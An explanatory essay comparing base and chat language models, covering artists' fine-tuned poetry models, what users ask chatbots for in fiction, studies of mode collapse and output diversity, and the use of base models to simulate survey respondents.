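Sasha Stiles, an American poet, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on her own writing and calls the resulting system Technelegy. It supplies the text for *A Living Poem*, an installation that went on show at the Museum of Modern Art in New York in 2025 and keeps rewriting itself. Fine-tuning a base model on one poet's poems with the ordinary next-token loss makes that poet's vocabulary and subjects much more likely without turning the model into an assistant. A striking line from Technelegy may therefore be a variation on something Stiles wrote.

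The model an artist starts from also matters, because a chat model fine-tuned on poems may still write somewhat like a chat model. OpenAI's later fine-tuning services mostly started from chat models, so a model described as "trained on the artist's work" may not be built on a base model.

Truth Terminal is further from a plain base model. Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, built it by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on chat logs, including conversations between copies of Claude, Anthropic's chat model. He gave it an account on X, where it became famous in 2024 for promoting a cryptocurrency. Its posts are obscene and mystical, but Ayrey chose logs that already had those qualities, so the posts are poor evidence of what Llama would write without that training.

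### What writers gain and what it costs

Rich and his co-editors most enjoyed the model's unexpected turns. Before OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in March 2023, they interviewed the model about its book. When they asked where it hoped the book would be in 20 years, its reply expressed a hope for enough money to buy new shoes. Rich chose to end his segment of the radio episode with "I Am a Sesamoid Bone", a poem he finds beautiful, in which the speaker is by turns a sweet potato, a thieving jackdaw and a rolling pin. Such jumps would look like mistakes in a story, but they work in a lyric poem because no image has to follow from the one before.

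A base model can imitate Larkin and then a satirical newspaper, but the editors write in *I Am Code* that the novelty of imitation soon wore off. They felt that the poets themselves were missing from the imitations. They liked the machine persona because it seemed to have something of its own to complain about, and once they settled on it, they used very little of the model's range of voices.

Writers also like that base models can end a story without a lesson. Vara gave the premise of her darkly comic story about an alcoholic woman to Sudowrite, a fiction tool that could use the model behind ChatGPT. Its version ended with the woman resolving to put things right. In a short story by base4 that Rich printed in Time, nobody learns anything. A hole spreads through an office while managers avoid mentioning it, and the staff end up fired and shouting obscenities at the building.

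Base models also write tidy endings: in Vara's first attempt, the sister recovers. The godlike speaker in the supposedly cheerful poem is just as conventional, though in a darker genre. But a writer can change a base model's ending by changing the opening, while some of a chat model's habits appear in every document it writes.

Vara wondered where those habits came from. Sil Hamilton, a researcher at McGill University, told her that OpenAI had probably made ChatGPT's prose bland by training it to follow instructions. Joanne Jang, who managed model behaviour at OpenAI, dismissed this analysis. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern sides with Hamilton and complains that people judge all language models by the chat versions. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) likewise says that safety training may discourage conflict and transgression in stories. But it reports, from a preliminary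 study of complete AI-generated novels, that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access and prompt it. Some of what writers dislike may therefore come from typing a short request into a chat window.

Longer works take more work to produce. A writer who generates five continuations for each passage and keeps one has to read about 400,000 words to produce an 80,000-word novel. The writer also has to remember the plot, because a fluent continuation may contradict an earlier chapter. Current models can take in far more text than GPT-3 could, which helps them stay consistent with earlier events, but it doesn't provide an outline or lead the model to return to a clue.

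Perhaps this is why the works described here are mostly poems, parodies, short essays and games. None of them is a conventional novel. They are limited evidence that base models write good fiction, because their makers mostly chose forms in which losing track of the plot does little harm.

Failures are also missing from this record, because a writer who spends a month with a base model and gets nothing usable has no book to promote and seldom writes about the attempt. The published cases document how skilled people made these works with base models. We can't tell from them what share of such projects fail, or whether the same person would have done worse with a chat model and equal patience.

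### What chat users ask for

Vara joined an online group for people testing Sudowrite's novel generator. She found hobbyists, fan fiction writers and a mother writing an adventure story for her son. She concluded that such products may appeal less to writers than to readers who want a particular story.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. A language model classified the conversations, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300. About 34% of the conversations contained a request for fiction, defined broadly to include role play. Of these, 49% were fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit.

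Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. If each user is counted only once, fiction's share falls from 34% to 7.1%. The site was free, required no account and was hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for people who work with machine learning, so its users weren't typical of ChatGPT users in general.

Gupta and colleagues found that these users favoured familiar genres and returned to the same story again and again. They grouped opening prompts that were nearly identical and computed each user's repetition rate as

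$$1-\frac{\text{number of groups}}{\text{number of fiction conversations}}$$

A user whose ten conversations all begin with the same prompt would have a rate of 90%. The average rate was 42% among users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the most active 2%, and 85% among the ten most active users.

Some of that increase comes from the formula, which caps a user with two conversations at 50% but lets one with 100 reach 99%. Heavy users also have more chances to repeat themselves by accident. But the cap makes the 42% average more impressive, since that average must include many people with only a few conversations.

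Some users seemed to want the opposite of what the poets and essayists wanted. The most prolific user started nearly the same scene thousands of times over several months, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour at school. Another user requested dozens of versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' marriage. GPT-3.5's versions included skipping heartbeats and narrowed eyes, which Gupta and colleagues call clichéd but pretty much what the user had asked for.

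However, the repetition they measured is in the prompts. Each prompt produced a new version, and the researchers argue that many users enjoyed seeing the same premise unfold differently. A Loom user does something similar when generating eight branches from one point, but then keeps one and moves on. Other users may have disliked the first result and tried again. The logs don't record why users repeated a prompt, and they can't show what these users would have chosen if offered a base model.

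The two groups also differ in which decisions they keep for themselves. The writer Ted Chiang has argued that art requires choices at every scale, and that a person who writes a prompt makes very few. Gupta and colleagues answer that readers of fan fiction may care mainly about the large choices, such as who falls in love with whom. Their users specified these choices in detail, in opening prompts with a median length of 103 words, and left the sentences to the model. Vara, who cared about every sentence, discarded the ones the model wrote.

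A base model would often be a worse tool for the first kind of reader. A list of 15 plot points looks like a writing exercise, and the model might continue it with a marking scheme or a second list. But the user who kept returning to the labour scene was already writing many prompts as long stretches of dialogue that break off mid-sentence, which a base model could have continued without any changes to the prompt.

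## How the range of outputs compares with that of chat models

A model shows mode collapse when it concentrates on a few outputs although many would be acceptable. Most published comparisons find more of it in chat models than in base models, whether the task is to write a poem, pick a random number or simulate a survey answer. The size of the difference depends heavily on the task and the kind of post-training.

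The cleanest comparisons start from one base model and vary only the post-training. West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four chat models made from it. Three follow an open recipe called Tulu. Tulu-SFT has had only supervised training, Tulu-DPO adds preference training, and Tulu-Full adds reinforcement learning to both. The fourth chat model is Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

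### Random numbers

West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. By a chi-squared measure, which adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, the chat models were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model. People favour 7 too, so the bias may have come from human text and grown during post-training. Every 70B model did worse than its 8B counterpart.

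Chat training seems to do more than lower a model's temperature, because raising the temperature didn't undo its effect. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8B chat models, going as high as 3, until each model's next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The chat models' answers were still less evenly distributed. Much of the added randomness seems to have gone to tokens that weren't valid answers.

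When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the 70B results partly reversed. The three Tulu models had more even overall counts than the base model, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23 compared with 29, although Llama-Instruct's was 44. This evenness came from avoiding repeats, since a sequence of ten without repeats omits only one of the 11 numbers. Ten fair draws contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for both base models and zero for every chat model. Avoiding repeats also makes the later numbers easier to predict, because someone who notices the pattern can narrow the tenth number to two candidates.

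### Games against an opponent that knows the odds

A computer can draw random numbers without a language model, so West and Potts also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's next-token distribution and played whatever beat its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

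| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | +71.4 | +71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | +33.8 | +51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | +6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

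The program wins when it correctly predicts the model's choice, so the model's loss rate is roughly the probability of its most likely choice. At hide-and-seek, the program found the 70B base model 24.5% of the time and Llama-Instruct 69.0% of the time. It would find a perfectly random hider 14.3% of the time (one in seven).

The 70B base model didn't play rock-paper-scissors randomly either. It lost 49.4% of its rounds, while a random player would lose a third and Llama-Instruct lost 67.1%. All the chat models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people do, while the base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

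A human opponent can't read a model's probabilities, so these scores overstate how much a model would lose by being predictable in ordinary play. West and Potts also worded the base model's prompts slightly differently. That could explain small gaps, such as the 4 to 6 points between the base model and Tulu-SFT at rock-paper-scissors, but it is less likely to explain gaps of 45 points or more at hide-and-seek.

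### Poems

For the poetry test, West and Potts had the 70B models write four-line poems on everyday topics. They entered five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full in contests on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Paid online raters compared the poems in pairs, judging in separate tasks which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. There were 12 contests, one for each topic and question, with 60 comparisons in each and 720 in total.

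| Question | Contests won by base | By Llama-Instruct | By Tulu-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The printed poems show the difference. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", four of them with "Softly darkness". The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters going insane. Its winning sleep poem addresses sleep with "thy" and sounds like minor nineteenth-century verse, so the raters may have considered a poem original because it stood out from the other 14. They had no way to judge whether it was new to literature.

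The originality result is fairly strong for such a small study. If the three models were equally likely to produce each winner, a given model would win all four contests about once in 81 tries. Winning none is much weaker evidence, since it would happen by luck about 20% of the time. Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, so the winner of any contest is uncertain. All the models also come from one family, and four-line poems don't test whether a model can sustain a story.

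Raters' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models, although one of its poems won a contest. Training on these preferences would therefore have pushed the model towards pleasant poems, with little reward for original ones.

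### Variety that is also good

Random letters would be extremely varied, so incoherent text can score well on a measure of variety alone. In the poetry test, West and Potts kept only outputs with the right number of lines, which removed some failures before the raters saw them. The low median rank suggests that many of the base model's remaining poems were poor.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) give a case where some of the extra variety is plainly error. They tested Llama 3 70B, with worked examples in the prompt, on science and maths questions that each have one right answer, so more variety mostly means more mistakes. At a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, the base model answered 78.0% correctly and the chat model 78.5%. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, the base model fell to 63.5% and the chat model to 75.9%.

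For open-ended tasks, a better measure is the number of different acceptable outputs in a batch. In an invented example, 40% of a base model's stories are acceptable, spread evenly over 100 plots, while 95% of a chat model's stories are acceptable, spread evenly over only five. In a batch of five stories, the base model gives an average of 2.0 different acceptable plots and the chat model 3.3. In a batch of 20, the base model gives 7.7 and the chat model 4.9, which is close to its maximum of five. The chat model is the better choice for someone who wants one usable story, but the base model may be better for someone who reads dozens of branches in Loom.

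In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) measured variety and quality on the same data. They had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B write emails, newsgroup posts, maths problems and coding questions from three examples each. To measure variety, they turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average similarity between texts.

| Generated data | Similarity, base | Similarity, chat |
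|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| Maths problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Coding questions | 0.468 | 0.389 |

The base model's outputs were less similar to one another, and so more varied, on three of the four tasks, even though its temperature was 0.7 and the chat model's was 1.0. In 500 newsgroup posts, the base model covered 19 of 20 discussion groups and the chat model covered 14 (a caption in the paper gives 60% for the chat model, which would be 12). On the coding questions, the base model kept copying phrases from its examples, which made its outputs more similar.

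To measure quality, Zhu and colleagues hid one generated text among three real ones and asked GPT-4o to find the worst. A judge who can't tell them apart would miss the generated text 75% of the time. On most tasks, GPT-4o missed the chat model's texts more often than the base model's, sometimes well over 75% of the time. A judge can prefer a generated text because it is more typical than the real ones, since real collections include odd items. The measure therefore shares some of the bias towards the ordinary that seems to narrow the range of chat models' outputs.

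Training another model on the generated data tests its variety and quality together. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 generated maths problems and tested it on 500 school problems from GSM8K. It solved 17.8% after training on the chat model's problems and about 22.4% after training on the base model's. With 500 test problems, a gap of under 5 points could be due to chance, but it is some evidence that the base model's variety helped, even though more of its individual problems were faulty.

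### Narrower choices and shared sentences

Yang and colleagues measure how many ways a text can go with what they call the branching factor. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, measured with natural logarithms, of a whole response $Y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$. If a model always had three equally likely next tokens, its branching factor would be 3. Over ten tokens, a factor of 3 is equivalent to 59,049 equally likely texts, and a factor of 1.2 to about six.

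In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, chat models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a response, the gap could reach a factor of ten, with about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model. This explains why sampling settings often have less effect on chat models. When one token has almost all the probability, truncation removes little. Yang and colleagues report that these settings change chat models' accuracy by less than 10%, but their own results include a drop of nearly 20% for the 8B chat model.

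The branching factor also falls as a text grows longer, in base and chat models alike. In an experiment, replacing the beginning of a response with random tokens made the branching factor jump before it fell again. A writer whose story has become predictable might therefore widen the range of continuations by adding something unexpected, although random tokens are an extreme version of this.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how similar whole responses are, which low entropy at each token doesn't show. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, they drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from base and RLHF-trained versions of Llama 2, adjusting top-p so that both versions used about equally varied phrases overall. The most common run of ten words still appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's responses on average, almost twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the RLHF model's responses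 shared a run of 25 words. In its answers to a question about Python and JavaScript, the same long phrases appeared in the same order, with more varied text between them.

Some of this difference comes from the prompts. If the prompt is only a question, a base model can continue it as many different kinds of document, which will share few sentences. Starting both models partway through an answer would make it possible to measure the variety among answers alone.

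Li and colleagues also found that chat models predict text less well than their base models, whether the text is web pages, scientific papers, news or even conversations with chat assistants. When the team trained both versions further on each kind of text, the chat models still predicted it less well, so the loss is more than a superficial change in their output that a little extra training can reverse.

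They argue that a model has to limit its own future options to write something long and coherent. It settles on fixed phrases that it can reliably reach, and these act as an outline. They think this loss of options may be unavoidable when a predictor is turned into an agent. The argument explains why the end of a response should follow from its beginning, but not why a hundred separate responses should share one outline, since a model could choose a different outline each time and then follow it.

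### Disagreement over the cause

The debate over what causes mode collapse began with a mistake about how OpenAI had trained a model. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared davinci, the GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus entered the question "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, often with a probability above 99% for each token. When janus inserted a sentence about people mistaking shadows for bugs, the response adapted briefly and then ended with its usual last sentence. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

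janus originally blamed RLHF and named it in the post's title. Several sources then told janus that text-davinci-002 hadn't been through RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of supervised training. janus changed the title, put a correction at the top and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The correction doesn't change the observations, but they are no longer evidence about RLHF.

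A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which, unlike text-davinci-002, was trained with RLHF. The newer model did not have text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97 as a random number. Across four prompts, the base model didn't have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models. The reply also used the base model davinci to reproduce one of janus's examples, in which a story's narrator kept leaving just as the plot was starting. Davinci wrote a similar exit in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature of 0.3.

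One commenter on the reply objected that next-token entropy can miss sameness that readers notice. If every story a model writes ends at a wedding, the wording may still be unpredictable. The shared phrases that Li and colleagues later found support this objection. The reply also concedes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that RLHF made that model's probabilities less accurate.

In a 2024 study, Kirk and colleagues found that separate samples became less diverse after RLHF. Yang and colleagues compared the contributions of different training stages in models with published intermediate checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised training lowered the branching factor for stories by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised training. In another set of models, supervised training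 lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17.

These results seem to conflict with those of West and Potts, whose supervised model usually stayed closest to the base model, but the two studies measure different things. Supervised training makes quizzes and forum threads unlikely, which removes many possible next tokens. Preference training can then make one acceptable answer much more likely than the others, and results on games and random numbers are especially sensitive to this. These effects would reconcile the studies, but nobody has tested this explanation by running both sets of measurements on the same models.

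Supervised training does not always narrow a model's range of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's outputs can be less or more varied than its training examples, depending on the model and the data. The range of outputs therefore depends on the range of the examples as well as the training method.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model toward low-variety continuations that the base model could already produce. They had Llama 3 70B Base write answers, with a small chat model supplying one word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the branching factor then fell. This fits their view that a few typical assistant words are enough to narrow what follows. But the chat model supplied words exactly where the base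 model was uncertain, so the design itself removed some of the uncertainty.

### How preferences can favour the typical

Preference training can narrow a model even if the reward accurately reflects what people like. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises a 2025 finding that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model gives a higher probability, even between responses matched for correctness. The effect of this typicality bias follows from the earlier formula for the ideal result of preference training. Suppose the reward is $r'(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $r'$ covers everything else people value. The formula then becomes

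$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r'(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares every starting probability. A response that was ten times as likely as another becomes 100 times as likely when people value both equally. Collecting more preferences doesn't help, because the extra data only measures the bias more precisely.

The evidence for individual words is more direct. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compiled 32 entries that researchers had identified as overused by language models. Almost all were more common in the output of a Llama chat model than in that of its base model, and human evaluators favoured them. But evaluators could reasonably like a word in each of a hundred separate comparisons and still dislike a model that always uses it.

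Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because some of the most dominant outputs in chat models appear not to have been the most likely ones in base models. Raising a base model's probabilities to a power would make its most likely outputs, such as the number 7, more dominant, but it wouldn't change their order.

### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four recent chat models five plain requests such as "Write a story", repeating each request 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

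The models share the setting more than the character names. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, while GPT more often uses Mara and OLMo more often uses Elara. Claude rarely uses any of the three. The word "lighthouse" is common in stories from all four models and most common in Claude's.

These words are rare in human writing. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's published training data and found that the words were rare in the pretraining text too, even in the part that a classifier labelled as fiction.

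Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, about 3,000, or 3.8%, include one of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the supervised data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The words are more concentrated in the later stages, although most of the stories that contain them are in the supervised data. These data may help explain why such stories dominate, but Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency alone can't explain it.

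In principle, a modest lead in reward could produce the rise from 3.8% to 88.3%. That rise multiplies the odds by about 190, which in the formula for preference training takes a lead of $\beta\ln 190$, or about 5.2 times $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.1, half a point would be enough. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the lead might come from models learning to avoid copyrighted characters and sex. Many of the other stories in the data are fan fiction, adult material or crude humour, so a model that learns this may fall back on a quiet tale about a lighthouse.

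The study could have tested part of this by comparing how often the 11 words appear in the chosen and rejected stories in the preference data, but it counted them only in the chosen ones. If the words are equally common in both, the preferences gave them no advantage. Several of the datasets also have names that refer to other developers' reasoning models, which may have written the text. That would help explain why unrelated companies' models share a setting. The study also didn't include a base model. The pretraining counts make it unlikely that one would write about lighthouses half the time, but sampling continuations of a story's opening from OLMo 3's base model would settle the question.

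### Attempts to combine variety with quality

The easiest way to get more varied outputs from a chat model is to change only the prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method, the user asks the model for several answers at once and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then having a program pick one at random according to those probabilities. Requesting five jokes makes the model write some that it would almost never produce if asked for just one, because a single request leads it to its most likely joke.

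Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. The scores below are the percentage of those answers the models covered when they could give up to 100.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
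| The same request, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o, and the original prompt did worse than the plain request on both. The test used factual lists, so the method might still help with stories. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4o. When they asked for several emails in one response, average similarity fell from 0.574 to 0.363, close to the 0.350 of the Llama base model. They conclude that prompting can't fully close the gap, though on this measure it nearly did.

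In a method called BARE, for "Base-Refine", a base model writes first versions from three examples, and a chat model then revises each one separately. The chat model's instructions are to keep the idea and correct faults such as unrealistic details or wrong answers. In one case, the base model wrote an ambiguous maths problem with a wrong solution, and the chat model clarified the question and corrected the reasoning. Because the idea for each problem comes from the base model, the revised set can keep most of the variety of the first versions.

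| Source of the maths problems | Score after training on them |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B chat | 17.8% |
| Llama 70B base | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B base, revised by Llama 70B chat | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B base, revised by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Revision raised the score by 7 points with Llama and 13 with GPT-4o, gains that chance would not easily explain with 500 test problems. The abstract reports a 101% improvement over data from chat models alone. That figure matches the difference between 35.8% for data revised by GPT-4o and 17.8% for data written by the weaker Llama chat model. Compared with data from GPT-4o alone, the gain is 60%. These results are also for maths exercises with checkable answers. A chat model that revised poems might remove the features that made them unusual.

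*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes BACo, a method that combines a base model and its chat version within a single text. Before each token, a router chooses which model will supply it, picking the base model where variety is useful and the chat model where quality matters more. Because the two models agree on most tokens, switching between them needn't make the text disjointed.

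It is hard to tell useful uncertainty from confusion. A base model may spread probability over many next tokens because a character could have any of a hundred names, or because the text has stopped making sense. A router that switched to the chat model at every uncertain point would narrow the range of text, as the chat model's words did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The method also requires both models' weights and next-token distributions, so nobody outside the company can use it with a commercial chat model whose base version is private.

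Developers can instead change post-training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to do this. DivPO selects preference data to keep rare but high-quality responses, CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise, and Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid outputs for the same task. If these methods work as intended, users would get more variety without having to find a base model, though they would still be writing with an assistant.

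## Simulating survey respondents and users

Social scientists use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and developers use them as stand-ins for chatbot users. Unlike a set of poems, answers to a survey question have a right amount of variety, because real people have answered the same question. Both groups can compare the output with records of what people said, so they can test whether the wider range of base models is also more accurate.

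A model can supply a distribution of opinion in two ways. In emulation, it writes individual answers and the researcher counts them. In estimation, it states the distribution directly, for example by giving a percentage for each option. A model can estimate the distribution if it knows how people's answers vary, even if it can't reproduce that variation in its own answers, which emulation requires.

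To emulate respondents with a base model, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Write a text that identifies a respondent, such as a short life story in the first person or an interview in which the participant has just named their party.
2. Add the survey question and a label or phrase that an answer would follow.
3. Sample many answers, from one simulated respondent or from each of several thousand.
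4. Assign each answer to one of the survey's options and compare the totals with the human data.

Some studies read the probabilities of the answer options from the next-token distribution instead of sampling answers. This takes less compute, but the result can depend on how the prompt labels and orders the options.

### Measuring the distance from human answers

The usual measure of error is total variation distance. If a share $H(i)$ of people and a share $M(i)$ of the model's answers choose option $i$, it is

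$$\mathrm{TVD}(H,M)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i)-M(i)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common, and equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two match. Here is an invented question about how worried people are about their bills:

| Answer | People | Model | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worried | 5% | 5% | 25% |
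| A little worried | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Fairly worried | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Very worried | 30% | 60% | 25% |

The model's errors are 0, 0, 30 and 30 points. Half their sum is 30 points, a distance of 0.30. The uniform guess is off by 20, 10, 25 and 5 points, which also gives 0.30, so by this measure the model is no better than a guess that requires no knowledge of people.

But the model's misplaced answers are only one step from where they belong. Wasserstein distance accounts for this by multiplying each misplaced share by the number of steps it must move. The model's distance is again 0.30, because 30% of the answers move one step, while the uniform guess scores 0.55. So a model can easily beat the uniform guess on one measure and only tie with it on the other.

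### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, used GPT-3 to create what they called silicon samples. For each participant in a large US election survey, they wrote a short first-person text giving the participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other details. They then measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. The survey supplied the mix of respondents and the model supplied the votes:

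$$P(\text{vote})=\sum_b P_{\text{model}}(\text{vote}\mid b)\,P_{\text{survey}}(b)$$

Here $b$ is a backstory, the text that describes one respondent. People who write on the web aren't a representative sample of voters. Taking the backstories from a representative survey corrects for this, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong about how people with a given background vote.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Individual votes that matched | Matches among pure independents |
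|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

Much of the agreement comes from telling the model which party the person supports. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans in every election and was 74% for weak partisans in the first two. For independents who leaned to neither party in 2020, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find this group hard to predict.

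GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so 2020 was the one election it couldn't have learned about. It matched more individual votes in 2020 than in the other elections, but its error in the total was also largest that year, at 6 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a total, so the total can get worse even when a model gets more individuals right, if its remaining errors lean further to one side. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for eleven recent chat and reasoning models. Adding details about each respondent made individual predictions more accurate but sometimes made the population totals worse.

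They also found that simulating more people reduced the random variation in the totals but not the bias, with little further change after 50 to 100 people. A sample of 10,000 simulated voters would have a margin of error of about 1 point, which would be badly misleading when the bias is 6 points.

Argyle and colleagues also tested open-ended text. GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a mixture of its lists and human ones. They thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. However, they correctly guessed the party of the real or simulated writer for 60.1% of the human lists and only 52.8% of GPT-3's, where chance would be 33%.

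In a third test, GPT-3 predicted a participant's answer to a twelfth question from an interview containing their answers to eleven others. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data, with an average difference of −0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) repeats this test to see whether the set-up changes the measured agreement. A researcher must choose a model, a temperature, a template and the details to include. Someone who tries twenty combinations and reports only the best will overstate how well the method works, as with the unevenly tuned samplers in the min-p dispute. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one group of questions and testing it on another.

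### Backstories written by the model

A list of traits such as age, race and party fits millions of different people. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, instead use life stories that a base model writes itself. In one of these, a person in their sixties remembers a mother who couldn't resist roses at 29 cents a stem when the family needed bread and milk. Their method, Anthology, works as follows:

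1. A base model continues the prompt "Tell me about yourself" many times at a temperature of 1. The published collection has about 10,000 stories.
2. The researchers put demographic questions to each story several times. A story may never mention income, so the result is a probability for each income group rather than a single answer.
3. They match each real participant with a story whose demographics fit.
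4. They add the participant's demographics to the story, then ask the survey questions in order, leaving earlier answers in the prompt.

The weight of a match is the product of the probabilities for the participant's traits. If a story has an 80% chance of belonging to a woman, 50% to someone aged 50 to 64 and 60% to a graduate, its weight for a participant with all three traits is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the simpler of two matching methods, each participant gets the story with the highest weight, even if another participant already has it.

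Moon and colleagues tested this on questions from three Pew Research Center surveys. The figures below are Wasserstein distances for two base models given either these matched stories or a short biography listing the participant's traits. The last column gives the distance between two random halves of the human sample, which is about as low as any simulation could go.

| Survey topic | Llama 3 70B, biography | Llama 3 70B, story | Mixtral 8x22B, biography | Mixtral 8x22B, story | Two human halves |
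|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

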